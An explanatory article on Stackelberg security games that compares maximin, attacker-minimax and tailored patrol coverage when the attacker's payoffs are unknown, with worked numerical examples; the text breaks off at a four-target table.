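# Defending Against an Attacker Whose Payoffs Are Unknown: When Game Models Need Not Know the Attacker's Intentions

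## What is a defence game, and where do the attacker's payoffs enter it?

A security game is a mathematical model of a conflict between a defender, who has too few guards to protect every target, and an attacker, who chooses one target to attack. The targets might be airport terminals, passenger flights or installations in a harbour. Police forces and other agencies have used such models to plan real patrols since 2007. Inspection games are closely related and cover problems such as arms inspections and border patrols.

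In most of these models, the defender's best plan depends on where the attacker will strike, and he strikes where he expects to gain most by his own valuation. A police force can roughly estimate its own losses but knows far less about how a terrorist cell or a smuggling ring ranks the same targets. So it matters how well a defender can do without that knowledge, and how much she loses by planning on a wrong guess. Both depend on where the attacker's payoffs enter the model, which they do at only one point.

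### Targets, guards and coverage

The standard definition, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give it, needs four numbers for each target. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. If the attacker strikes target $t$ while a guard covers it, the defender gets $U_d^c(t)$ and the attacker gets $U_a^c(t)$. If no guard covers it, they get $U_d^u(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$. (By convention the defender is "she" and the attacker "he".) The numbers can be anything at all, provided that protection helps her and hurts him:

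$$U_d^c(t) > U_d^u(t), \qquad U_a^u(t) > U_a^c(t).$$

That condition is nearly always reasonable, but it can fail when the players meet repeatedly. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) describes an attacker who would lose more in later rounds by destroying an asset than he would gain now. Guarding the asset then makes it a more attractive target, because a guarded asset survives the strike.

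Nothing else about the guards' positions affects the payoffs. In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues (2012) give the example of an airport, where a successful attack on Terminal 1 leaves the defender with the same payoff whether her guard was at Terminal 2 or Terminal 3.

If a defender kept to a fixed timetable, an attacker could watch for a few weeks and then strike where the guards were absent, so she draws her schedule at random. Suppose she has two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and C matters little. In an example from *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, she puts the checkpoints on A and B with probability 70 per cent, on A and C with probability 15 per cent, and on B and C with probability 15 per cent. The coverage of a road is the probability that a guard is there when the attack comes, which is 85 per cent for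 A, 85 per cent for B and 30 per cent for C. These add up to 200 per cent because there are two checkpoints.

If each guard can protect any single target, the defender can produce any list of coverages in which no coverage exceeds 1 and the total does not exceed the number of guards. Air marshals have less freedom because they must fly tours that bring them home. If there is one marshal, and each tour covers either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, no lottery can give flights 1 and 3 coverage of 1/2 each and flight 2 coverage of 0.

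### Expected payoffs

Because the schedule is random, each player has to think in averages. If the attacker strikes target $t$ and its coverage is $c_t$, the expected payoffs are

$$U_d(t,c) = U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\bigl[U_d^c(t) - U_d^u(t)\bigr],$$

$$U_a(t,c) = U_a^u(t) - c_t\,\bigl[U_a^u(t) - U_a^c(t)\bigr].$$

Each player starts from the payoff without a guard, and coverage moves the expectation towards the payoff with one.

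Ordóñez and colleagues illustrate the payoffs with a target where the defender gets 5 for a covered attack and −20 for an uncovered one, while the attacker gets −10 and 30. At a coverage of one half, the defender expects −7.5 and the attacker expects 10. At three quarters, the defender expects −1.25 and the attacker expects 0. More coverage raises the defender's expected payoff and lowers the attacker's, but by different amounts. Security games therefore need not be zero-sum, which would require one player's gain to always equal the other's loss.

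### Best response and commitment

A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the other player does. The attacker's best response is the target $t$ with the largest $U_a(t,c)$.

If both players choose at the same time, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies, possibly random, in which each is a best response to the other. But patrols go on for months and people can watch them, so most work on security uses a commitment model, also called a Stackelberg game. The defender first commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not which targets are covered that day, and then picks his target.

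Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who can openly commit to a randomized strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example, which is not itself a security game. One player chooses top or bottom, and the other chooses left or right. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are (1, 1) at top left, (3, 0) at top right, (0, 0) at bottom left and (2, 1) at bottom right. In simultaneous play, top is always better for the first player, so the second answers with left and the first gets 1. If the first player instead commits to a coin toss between top and bottom, the second expects 0.5 from either left or right. If the second player then chooses right, the first gets 2.5 on average.

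Supposing that the second player chooses right is an assumption, since that player has no reason to prefer it. The usual rule is that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader, and a solution under this rule is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) still adopts the rule for its security game. Although the rule looks far too generous to the defender, it is commonly justified on the grounds that she can break the tie herself by slightly reducing coverage of the target where she would like the attack to come. The attacker then strictly prefers that target, and the change reduces her payoff very little.

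Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, checked when this defence of the tie rule works. They point out that ties are normal, because a defender who wastes no protection tends to leave several targets equally attractive. If guards can cover single targets freely, and the target the defender would rather see attacked has some coverage to give up, removing a sliver of it breaks the tie in the defender's favour. This may not work when schedules restrict which targets guards can cover together. In one of their games, with four targets and one guard, the tie rule predicts a payoff of −1/3 for the defender, but small shifts from that coverage can secure only −2/3, while a quite different coverage would secure close to −1/2. In random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards, the tie rule overstated what the defender could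 secure in 18 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the setting.

A further problem, more important here, is that the defender can't nudge an attacker off a tie unless she knows where his ties are, and for that she needs to know his payoffs.

Korzhyk and colleagues note that in the commitment model, only the defender needs to know her opponent's payoffs. She uses them to compute her best coverage, while the attacker needs only his own payoffs and the coverage he has observed. In the simultaneous game, the attacker cannot see the coverage and has to infer it from what the defender values. Korzhyk and colleagues think this assumption is much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that this may be why the deployed systems use commitment.

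### Three targets and one guard

The following game is small enough to solve by hand, so we can use it to compare different methods on the same numbers. It comes from Korzhyk and colleagues, who used it to show that security games can behave quite unlike zero-sum games. One guard can stand at any one of three targets.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff, target covered | 1 | 2 | 3 |
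| Defender's payoff, target uncovered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's payoff, target covered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's payoff, target uncovered | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker values all three targets equally and only wants to avoid being stopped. The defender gains most from stopping him at target 3. With coverages $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ that add up to 1, her expected payoff from an attack on target $t$ is $t \times c_t$ and his is $1 - c_t$, so he attacks the target with the least coverage.

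Take coverages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which are not meant to be clever. The defender expects 0.5 if the attack comes at target 1, 0.8 at target 2 and 0.3 at target 3. She can work out all three figures without knowing anything about the attacker. Which of them she actually gets is up to him:

| Attacker's payoffs at uncovered targets 1, 2, 3 | His expected payoffs | Target he attacks | Defender's expected payoff |
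|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.5, 1.2, 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 |

The first row is the attacker of the running example, and the other two are variations on him. His payoffs never appear in the defender's formula. They do a single job, which is to determine the target he attacks given the coverage. In symbols, he attacks

$$t^*(c) = \mathrm{argmax}_t\; U_a(t,c),$$

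with the tie rule if several targets come out equal, and she receives $U_d(t^*(c),c)$.

The defender therefore does not need to know how badly the attacker wants to succeed in general, only how his gains and losses at one target compare with those at another. If all his payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number $\alpha$ and the same constant $\beta$ is added to each, his expected payoff at each target changes from $U_a(t,c)$ to $\alpha\,U_a(t,c)+\beta$. The order of the targets stays the same, and so does his choice. For example, multiplying the payoffs of the attacker in the first row by 40 and subtracting 10 gives an attacker who gets 30 at any uncovered target and −10 at any covered one. Against coverages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 he expects 10, 14 and 26, so he also attacks target 3.

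The change must apply to every outcome alike. Doubling his payoff at target 1 alone moved the attack in the second row of the table. Staying at home also counts as an outcome if the model allows it, as Pita and colleagues' airport model does. If both attackers get a payoff of 0 for staying at home, the one with payoffs of 30 and −10 will call off the attack when coverage exceeds three quarters everywhere, while the one with payoffs of 1 and 0 will still prefer to try. They differ because the multiplication and subtraction were not applied to the payoff for staying at home. In the running example, the attacker always attacks.

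### Why the attacker's payoffs are estimates

The first well-known deployment was ARMOR, a scheduling program for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. It began placing vehicle checkpoints in August 2007 and assigning bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals that November. A second program, IRIS, has scheduled US air marshals since October 2009, according to An and Tambe's *Game Theory for Security*. Both programs compute the best coverage for the defender to commit to, so both need the attacker's payoffs as an input.

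Nobody at the airport could ask the attackers for their payoffs, so experts supplied formulas that calculate both sides' payoffs from passenger loads, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attack would bring. The police were also unsure what kind of attacker they faced, and Pita and colleagues report that they settled on four types.

The attacker's payoffs can differ from the defender's payoffs with the sign reversed. Pita and colleagues rejected sign reversal for the airport because an attacker may benefit from the publicity even if the police catch him. Korzhyk and colleagues, citing the risk analyst Vicki Bier, similarly say that the attacker cares about an attack's cost and propaganda value, both of which may matter little to the defender.

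Payoff estimates tend to be cruder when a game has many targets. In a trial of IRIS on real data, one week had 2,571 valid flights, so entering four payoffs for each would have required 10,284 numbers. The designers instead had users enter 114 values for attributes of flights, and the program calculated each flight's payoffs from those. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake about one attribute affects every flight that shares it.

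There is more data on street crime. Ordóñez and colleagues used two years of police reports to estimate criminals' payoffs in a district of Santiago, Chile. They set the gain from a successful crime at the average amount stolen, and the loss from an arrest at the income a criminal would forgo in jail. For one of their nine types of criminal, the gain was $182 and the loss $638. Even these estimates rest on the assumption that criminals mind jail only because they lose income.

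Outsiders can hardly check the target values used in deployed systems. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) write in *GUARD* that these values remain largely inaccessible to researchers, and they build substitutes from public records such as census counts and the movements of tagged elephants. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) write in their survey of the field, *Stackelberg Security Games*, that the parameters of a game model are "never known with certainty".

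### Three ways to choose the coverage

A defender in this position could plan from her own payoffs alone. The maximin defence is the coverage that makes her own worst case as good as possible:

$$\max_c\, \min_t\; U_d(t,c).$$

The defender assigns her guards to make her payoff as high as possible if the attacker hits the target that would leave her worst off. This calculation does not use the attacker's payoffs, so errors about them cannot affect the result.

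She could also do the reverse and look only at his. The attacker-minimax defence is the coverage that makes the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible:

$$\min_c\, \max_t\; U_a(t,c).$$

Although attacker-minimax ignores the defender's own payoffs, it is a better guide for her than maximin in a large class of games. The two are equivalent in zero-sum games but differ in the running example.

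The tailored defence uses both sets of payoffs. The defender makes a guess $\hat U_a$ about the attacker's payoffs, works out which target he would attack under each possible coverage if the guess were right, and picks the coverage that then serves her best:

$$\max_c\; U_d(\hat t(c),c), \qquad \hat t(c) = \mathrm{argmax}_t\; \hat U_a(t,c).$$

ARMOR and IRIS produce defences of this kind, with ARMOR using several guesses about the attacker's payoffs, each weighted by a probability. The calculated gains are large. Pita and colleagues calculated that on a Friday three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule would give the airport police a payoff of 1.37, compared with −1.47 for six teams sent to terminals with equal probability. In the example in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, tailored coverage cuts the defender's expected loss by about 80 per cent compared with uniform coverage. Both calculations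 assume that the attacker's real payoffs are the ones in the model.

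## What can a defender guarantee without knowing what the attacker wants?

A defender who knows only her own payoffs can still guarantee herself a minimum expected payoff, whoever attacks. The maximin defence makes that minimum as high as possible.

### Computing the maximin defence

The defender looks for the largest number $v$ such that an attack on any target leaves her with at least $v$ on average. If she has $k$ guards, each of whom can protect any single target, she solves

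$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{c,\,v}\quad & v \\
\text{subject to}\quad & U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\bigl[U_d^c(t)-U_d^u(t)\bigr] \ge v \quad\text{for every target } t, \\
& \textstyle\sum_t c_t \le k, \qquad 0 \le c_t \le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The unknowns $v$ and $c_t$ are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently even with many targets.

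Rearranging the first condition gives the coverage that each target needs:

$$c_t \ge \frac{v-U_d^u(t)}{U_d^c(t)-U_d^u(t)}.$$

The defender can start with a low $v$ and raise it until she runs out of guards. She doesn't guard a target if even a successful attack there would leave her with more than $v$.

In the running example she gets 1, 2 or 3 for stopping an attack at target 1, 2 or 3, and 0 if it succeeds. The three targets therefore need coverages of at least $v$, $v/2$ and $v/3$. She has one guard, so

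$$v+\frac{v}{2}+\frac{v}{3}=\frac{11v}{6}\le 1, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad v\le\frac{6}{11}.$$

At $v = 6/11$ the coverages are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, or about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. An attack on any target then gives her a payoff of 6/11, since $1\times 6/11 = 2\times 3/11 = 3\times 2/11$. If she moved any coverage from one target to another, her payoff from an attack on the first would drop below 6/11.

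She covers target 1 most, although stopping an attack there brings her least. Because each success there is worth so little, she needs more of them to match her average at the other targets. Equal coverage of 1/3 each would guarantee her only 1/3, and the coverages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 considered earlier would guarantee only 0.3.

### Why the guarantee holds and why she cannot improve on it

The maximin coverage $c^*$ guarantees the defender at least $v^*$ whatever the attacker's payoffs are, because $U_d(t,c^*)\ge v^*$ for every target $t$. If the attacker picks his target at random, her expected payoff is an average of these values, so it is at least $v^*$ too. The guarantee also holds if he is irrational, has never watched the guards, or breaks ties in the way that hurts her most.

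No coverage can guarantee more than $v^*$. Suppose the attacker's payoff is always the defender's with the sign reversed. In the running example, he gets 0 for a successful attack and −1, −2 or −3 if a guard stops him at target 1, 2 or 3. He responds to any coverage $c$ by attacking the target where she does worst, so she receives $\min_t U_d(t,c)$. By definition, $v^*$ is the highest value this minimum can take. If she covers the targets equally, for example, he expects −1/3, −2/3 and −1 at targets 1, 2 and 3, so he attacks target 1 and she receives 1/3.

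The opposed attacker can hold her to 6/11 even if he cannot see her coverage. He attacks targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and her expected payoff is then

$$\frac{6}{11}\,c_1+\frac{3}{11}\,(2c_2)+\frac{2}{11}\,(3c_3)=\frac{6}{11}\,(c_1+c_2+c_3)=\frac{6}{11},$$

however she divides her guard's time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, which one player can guarantee and the other can hold her to. This is the minimax theorem. As Korzhyk and colleagues note, maximin, Nash equilibrium and commitment all give the same answer in these games, so the defender gains nothing from committing first if the attacker is exactly opposed to her.

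### What knowing the attacker is worth

Let $V(U_a)$ be the best payoff that a defender can get under commitment when she knows the attacker's payoffs $U_a$. She is free to ignore that knowledge and use the maximin coverage, so

$$V(U_a)\;\ge\; U_d(t^*(c^*),c^*)\;\ge\; v^* \;=\; V(-U_d).$$

A fully informed defender therefore never does worse against another attacker than against the opposed one. The gap $V(U_a)-v^*$ measures how much she gains from knowing the attacker's payoffs. In some games it slightly overstates this gain, because the maximin defence can bring her more than $v^*$ if he attacks a target where she does better. In the running example the gap is exact, because the maximin defence gives her 6/11 whichever target he attacks.

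| Attacker's payoffs at uncovered targets 1, 2, 3 | Best coverage if she knows them | Target he attacks | Her payoff | Worth of knowing him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Exactly opposed to hers | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | Any | 0.55 | 0 |

The attackers in the first three rows get 0 at covered targets, and ties are broken in the defender's favor. Knowing the attacker in the second row gains the defender almost nothing, because he prefers the target where she benefits least from stopping him. The figures assume that her knowledge is correct. If she tailors her coverage to a wrong guess, she can get less than 6/11.

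### From battlefields to stadiums

Military planners had a similar rule before they had the mathematics for it. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, describes the American doctrine that a commander should choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities, regardless of the enemy's intentions. Haywood analysed two Second World War battle decisions, developed the doctrine's analogy with von Neumann's theory, and called the doctrine conservative.

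Ushakov (2006), in *Counter-Terrorism*, applied the idea to terrorism, explicitly because a defender does not generally know what terrorists intend. Ushakov assumes they will choose the type of attack that the defences are least likely to stop. A site is then only as safe as its protection against that type, so money spent raising protection against one type above the rest is wasted. The cheapest way to reach a given level of safety is to reach exactly that level against every type of attack.

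Ushakov uses the same method as the running example, but equalises the probability of stopping the attack rather than the defender's expected payoff. The two are equivalent for a single site if losing it does the same harm however it is attacked. To compare different sites, Ushakov still needs experts to weight each one.

Ushakov gives the example of a stadium that might face a suicide bomber, a truck full of explosives or a crashing private plane. Bag checks, spot searches and sniffer dogs defend against the bomber, road blocks against the truck, and an armed helicopter against the plane. With invented prices, protection of at least 0.95 against all three attacks costs 99 units, and protection of at least 0.995 costs 273.

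### The price of caution

The helicopter accounts for 75 of the 99 units needed for protection of 0.95, and for 200 of the 273 needed for 0.995. If the planners knew that nobody was considering a plane, they could get 0.995 against the bomber and the truck for 73 units, less than they now use for 0.95. The main argument against maximin is that the defender spends resources on protection against motives that may not exist.

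Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, makes the objection in general terms. A maximin player treats every game as if it were zero-sum, and so throws away whatever she knows about her opponent's preferences. In games that are not zero-sum, the usual alternative is a Nash equilibrium, which gives each player at least her maximin value. But it may give her no more than that, as in this game from Ismail's paper, where each cell lists the first player's payoff and then the second's:

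| | Second player chooses a | Second player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses a** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **First player chooses b** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the first player chooses a with probability 3/4, the second chooses a with probability 1/2, and their expected payoffs are 3 and 4. Their maximin strategies guarantee them the same expected payoffs. The equilibrium strategies guarantee less and offer no higher expected payoff in return. For example, if the first player uses her equilibrium strategy and the second player chooses b, she gets only 2 on average.

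Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed an equivalent game in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972). According to Ismail, they did not know what to recommend but thought that maximin seemed preferable, while John Harsanyi had already argued in 1966 that players should use it in such games. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests...* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) quotes Aumann's firmer view in 1985 that it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

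Hargreaves Heap and Seven even construct games in which two maximin players both do better than in any Nash equilibrium. This result is of little use to a defender, because it requires her opponent to play maximin too. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, observes that other strategies may give better payoffs than maximin, but that players need restraint and co-operation to benefit from them. A defender who commits to a strategy can often do better than maximin without co-operation. For example, she gets 1 instead of 6/11 against the first attacker in the table of informed payoffs, because he pursues his own interests and she knows what they are.

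How much a player gives up by being cautious varies a great deal from game to game. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) studied a network in which many agents share the load, and found that an agent can guarantee 8/9 of what it would get in a Nash equilibrium. At the other extreme, Ismail adds a third option for each player to the game above. Whoever uses it gets 0, and an opponent who does not use it gets slightly less than 0. Maximin players both switch to this option because nothing else now guarantees them as much as 0, even though neither would want to give up an expected payoff of 3 or 4 for it.

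The same thing can happen in a security game. Suppose the running example has a fourth target, where the defender gets 0.1 for stopping an attack and 0 if it succeeds. She needs a coverage of $10v$ there to average $v$, so the guaranteed value falls from 6/11 to 6/71, or about 0.08. The guard now spends 85 per cent of the time at the new target. An opposed attacker would go there if she left it open. But if no real attacker is interested in it, she has given up most of her payoff at the other three targets without gaining anything.

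### Can the damage exceed what a zero-sum model predicts?

Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025) have nearly the opposite worry. They argue that treating a drone attack on a city as zero-sum misrepresents the adversary and "could cause damage that exceeds model expectations". *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* computes how a city should deploy its defence drones, and it gives the two sides separate payoffs because an attacker may care more about infrastructure while the defender cares more about civilian casualties.

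Whether this can happen depends on whose losses go into the model. Suppose one defence drone must protect a power station and a market, and an attack on a covered target does no damage. If an attack on the power station succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3. If an attack on the market succeeds, she loses 3 and he gains 1.

If the planners build a zero-sum model from the defender's true losses, they cover the power station with probability 1/4 and the market with probability 3/4. Her expected loss is then 3/4 at either target. The attacker actually much prefers the power station and strikes there, so the model is wrong about him, but she still loses 3/4 on average, as the planners calculated. No other attacker could make her expected loss higher if these are the only targets he can strike. She can still lose 3 in a single attack if it hits the market while the drone is elsewhere,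 because the guarantee applies only to the average.

Suppose the planners make the game zero-sum by assuming that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. They cover the power station with probability 3/4 and the market with probability 1/4, and again calculate an expected loss of 3/4. But the defender's true expected loss from an attack on the market is $3\times 3/4 = 2.25$, three times their figure. The attacker has no reason to avoid the market, because he expects 3/4 from either target. The guarantee also fails if the planners average the two sides' values. They then calculate an expected loss of 1, but her expected loss from an attack on the market is 1.5.

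The warning from Mutzari and colleagues therefore applies to models that distort the defender's losses, but not to models that misrepresent only the attacker's motives. They use the same reasoning to defend their assumption that the attacker knows the defender's strategy. They write that overestimating his capabilities could make the defence less effective, but "the caused damage will not exceed model expectations". If a model overestimates his hostility, the damage likewise will not exceed what the model predicts.

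By using the zero-sum model with her true losses, the defender gives up the chance to lose less. If she knew this attacker's payoffs, she could cover the power station slightly less than three quarters of the time, so that he still just preferred to attack it, and cut her expected loss from 3/4 to about 1/4. That coverage is almost the same as in the model built on the attacker's gains, and it carries the same danger that if he turns out to prefer the market even slightly, her expected loss would be about 2.25.

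## When does the best defence depend on the attacker's payoffs?

The maximin defence depends only on the defender's own payoffs. But if she and the attacker choose at the same time, her equilibrium coverage depends only on the attacker's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a simultaneous security game, the coverages that can be part of a Nash equilibrium are exactly the attacker-minimax defences, which make the attacker's best payoff as low as possible.

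This is surprising, because the defender does not care about the attacker's payoff for its own sake. It is also unusual, since players normally need to know both sides' payoffs to work out an equilibrium, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out.

The running example shows why the defender's own payoffs do not affect her best defence. If she uses the maximin coverages of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, the attacker expects 5/11, 8/11 and 9/11 at the three targets, so he prefers target 3. If she expects him to attack there, she would rather keep her guard at target 3 all the time. He would then prefer target 1 or 2, and she would want to move the guard again. This stops only when he is indifferent among the targets he might attack, and his payoffs determine which coverages make him indifferent.

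The defender's payoffs determine how often the attacker attacks each target, because his attack probabilities have to leave her with no reason to move the guard. In the running example, she covers each target with probability 1/3, and he attacks targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. He expects 2/3 whichever target he attacks. An exactly opposed attacker would use the same probabilities, so she again expects 6/11 wherever she puts the guard.

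### How the proof works

Korzhyk and colleagues compare the original game with a companion game that is zero-sum. The attacker keeps his payoffs, and the defender's payoffs become his with the sign reversed:

$$\bar U_d^c(t) = -U_a^c(t), \qquad \bar U_d^u(t) = -U_a^u(t).$$

In the companion game, the defender's only aim is to minimise the attacker's payoff, so by the minimax theorem her equilibrium coverages are the attacker-minimax defences. The remaining step is to show that her equilibrium coverages are the same in the original game.

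Let $a_t$ be the probability that he attacks target $t$. Let $\Delta_d(t) = U_d^c(t)-U_d^u(t)$ be what she gains if a guard is present during an attack on $t$, and let $\Delta_a(t) = U_a^u(t)-U_a^c(t)$ be what he loses. If she switches from coverage $c'$ to coverage $c$, her expected payoff in the original game changes by

$$\sum_t a_t\,(c_t-c'_t)\,\Delta_d(t).$$

In the companion game the same formula applies with $\Delta_a(t)$ in place of $\Delta_d(t)$. Because the two games weight the targets differently, the same attack probabilities can call for different coverages. The proof corrects for this by rescaling the attack probabilities:

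$$\bar a_t = \lambda\, a_t\, \frac{\Delta_d(t)}{\Delta_a(t)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the positive number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If we put $\bar a_t$ into the companion game's formula, $\Delta_a(t)$ cancels and the result is $\lambda$ times the change in the original game. A coverage is therefore a best response to $a$ in the original game exactly when it is a best response to $\bar a$ in the companion game.

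The attacker has the same payoffs in both games. Since $\Delta_d(t)$ and $\Delta_a(t)$ are both positive, the rescaling doesn't change which targets are on his list. If every target on the list is a best response to the defender's coverage, he can attack them in any proportions and still be best responding. So $c$ and $a$ form an equilibrium of the original game exactly when $c$ and $\bar a$ form an equilibrium of the companion game, and the defender has the same equilibrium coverages in both.

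In the running example, $\Delta_d(t)/\Delta_a(t)$ is 1, 2 and 3 at the three targets. Multiplying the attack probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 by these ratios gives 6/11 at every target, so after rescaling to sum to 1, the attacker chooses each target with probability 1/3.

The argument assumes that protection helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and that the attacker attacks only one target. It still holds when guards' movements are restricted, as with air marshals who have to fly complete tours.

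The defender need not worry about which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because security games, like their companion zero-sum games, have interchangeable equilibria. Her strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with his strategy from any other. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the defender's can vary. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two targets and one guard. The defender gets 1 for stopping an attack at target 1, 2 for stopping one at target 2, and 0 otherwise. The attacker gets 2 for attacking target 1 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded. For attacking target 2, he gets 1 if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. In every equilibrium she guards target 1, so he gets 1 at either target. If he always attacks target 1, she gets 1. If he attacks target 2 a third of the time, that is also an equilibrium, but she gets 2/3.

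### Computing the attacker-minimax defence

Let $E^*$ be the lowest value to which the defender can hold the attacker's best payoff. If she has $k$ guards, each of whom can protect any single target, her coverage is

$$c_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{U_a^u(t)-E^*}{U_a^u(t)-U_a^c(t)} & \text{if } U_a^u(t)\ge E^*,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $E^*$ set so that the coverages add up to $k$. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that this is her only equilibrium coverage, provided that no target gives the attacker exactly $E^*$ when a guard is certain to be there. The defender's payoffs do not appear in the formula.

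In the running example, each target needs coverage of $1-E^*$. The defender has one guard, so $3(1-E^*)=1$, which gives $E^*=2/3$ and coverage of 1/3 for each target. These coverages would be the same if stopping an attack at target 3 were worth 300 to her instead of 3. But if the attacker got 2 instead of 1 from a successful attack on target 1, $E^*$ would be 0.8 and the coverages would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

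| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximin coverage** | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |
| Defender's expected payoff | 6/11 | 6/11 | 6/11 |
| Attacker's expected payoff | 5/11 | 8/11 | 9/11 |
| **Attacker-minimax coverage** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Defender's expected payoff | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Attacker's expected payoff | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Maximin makes the defender indifferent to where the attack comes, while attacker-minimax makes the attacker indifferent about which target to attack. Maximin gives extra protection to target 1, where success is worth least to the defender. Attacker-minimax does not, because the attacker has no special interest in that target.

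The difference is larger with the earlier fourth target, where maximin keeps the guard 85 per cent of the time. If the attacker would get only 0.5 from a successful attack there, attacker-minimax leaves it unguarded, because he can already expect 2/3 elsewhere. If 0.5 is right, this frees the guard to protect the other targets. If he would actually get 1, he will attack the unguarded target and the defender will get nothing.

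### What his payoffs are worth if he cannot watch

In the equilibrium of the running example, the defender gets 6/11 on average, the same as she can guarantee herself by playing maximin. The attacker also gets only the 2/3 on average that he can guarantee himself by attacking each target with probability 1/3. According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, John Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable".

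The equality holds whenever each guard can protect any single target and both defences give every target some coverage but none full coverage. The attacker's equilibrium probabilities are then proportional to $1/\Delta_d(t)$, which makes the defender's equilibrium payoff equal to the maximin value. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, cites a similar result that, under fairly general conditions, maximin guarantees the same expected payoff as an equilibrium that uses every available strategy.

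The theorem by itself is a weak argument for estimating the attacker's payoffs. In the running example, a defender who covers each target equally gets 6/11 only if the attacker plays his part of the equilibrium, and she gets 1/3 if he always attacks target 1. With the maximin coverage, she gets 6/11 in both cases. Knowing his payoffs becomes useful to her when he can watch her patrols, because her coverage then influences where he attacks.

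### When commitment leads to the same coverage

In the running example, equal coverage gives the defender a payoff of 1 under commitment instead of 6/11, because the attacker chooses target 3 under the tie rule. Her best committed coverage is the same as her equilibrium coverage in simultaneous play. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the two always match if any subset of a schedule is also a schedule, that is, if a guard who can protect several targets on one tour can also skip some of them.

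Suppose the defender commits to a coverage $c$ that leaves the attacker with more than $E^*$. She could instead start from an attacker-minimax coverage and remove just enough protection from his favourite targets under $c$ that he slightly prefers them to all others. He then expects barely more than $E^*$ from them, which is less than he expected under $c$, so they must have more coverage than they did under $c$. He still attacks one of these targets, and she does better at each of them, so $c$ was not her best choice.

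For example, if she covers the three targets with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, he attacks target 3 and she gets 0.3. If she instead starts with probability 1/3 on each target and slightly reduces the coverage of target 3, he still attacks target 3, but she gets almost 1.

Korzhyk and colleagues set out to answer whether a defender needs to know if the attacker is watching. A defender who can plan in this way doesn't, since the same coverage is right in either case. The canine patrols and checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet the condition because each protects a single target. Air marshals do not, because they must fly whole tours. In principle a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on some flights, but he would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe him.

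Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, reached a similar result for a state that distributes its resources over several sites before a terrorist group decides where to strike. In the classic Blotto game, two players simultaneously divide their forces over several fronts, and many versions have only very complicated equilibria in which both players randomise. Powell's sequential version always has a simple equilibrium without randomisation, in which the defender makes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible even though the game is not zero-sum. If several sites are then equally good for the attacker, it strikes the one where the defender expects to lose least.

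To follow this rule, the defender must know how the attacker ranks the sites. In an earlier article, *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), Powell therefore treated a defender who is unsure of the terrorists' preferred targets as a separate case.

### When commitment leads to a different coverage

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and one guard, who can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Each cell lists the payoff when the target is guarded, then the payoff when it is not.

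| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10, 9 | −2, −3 | 1, 0 |
| Attacker | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 |

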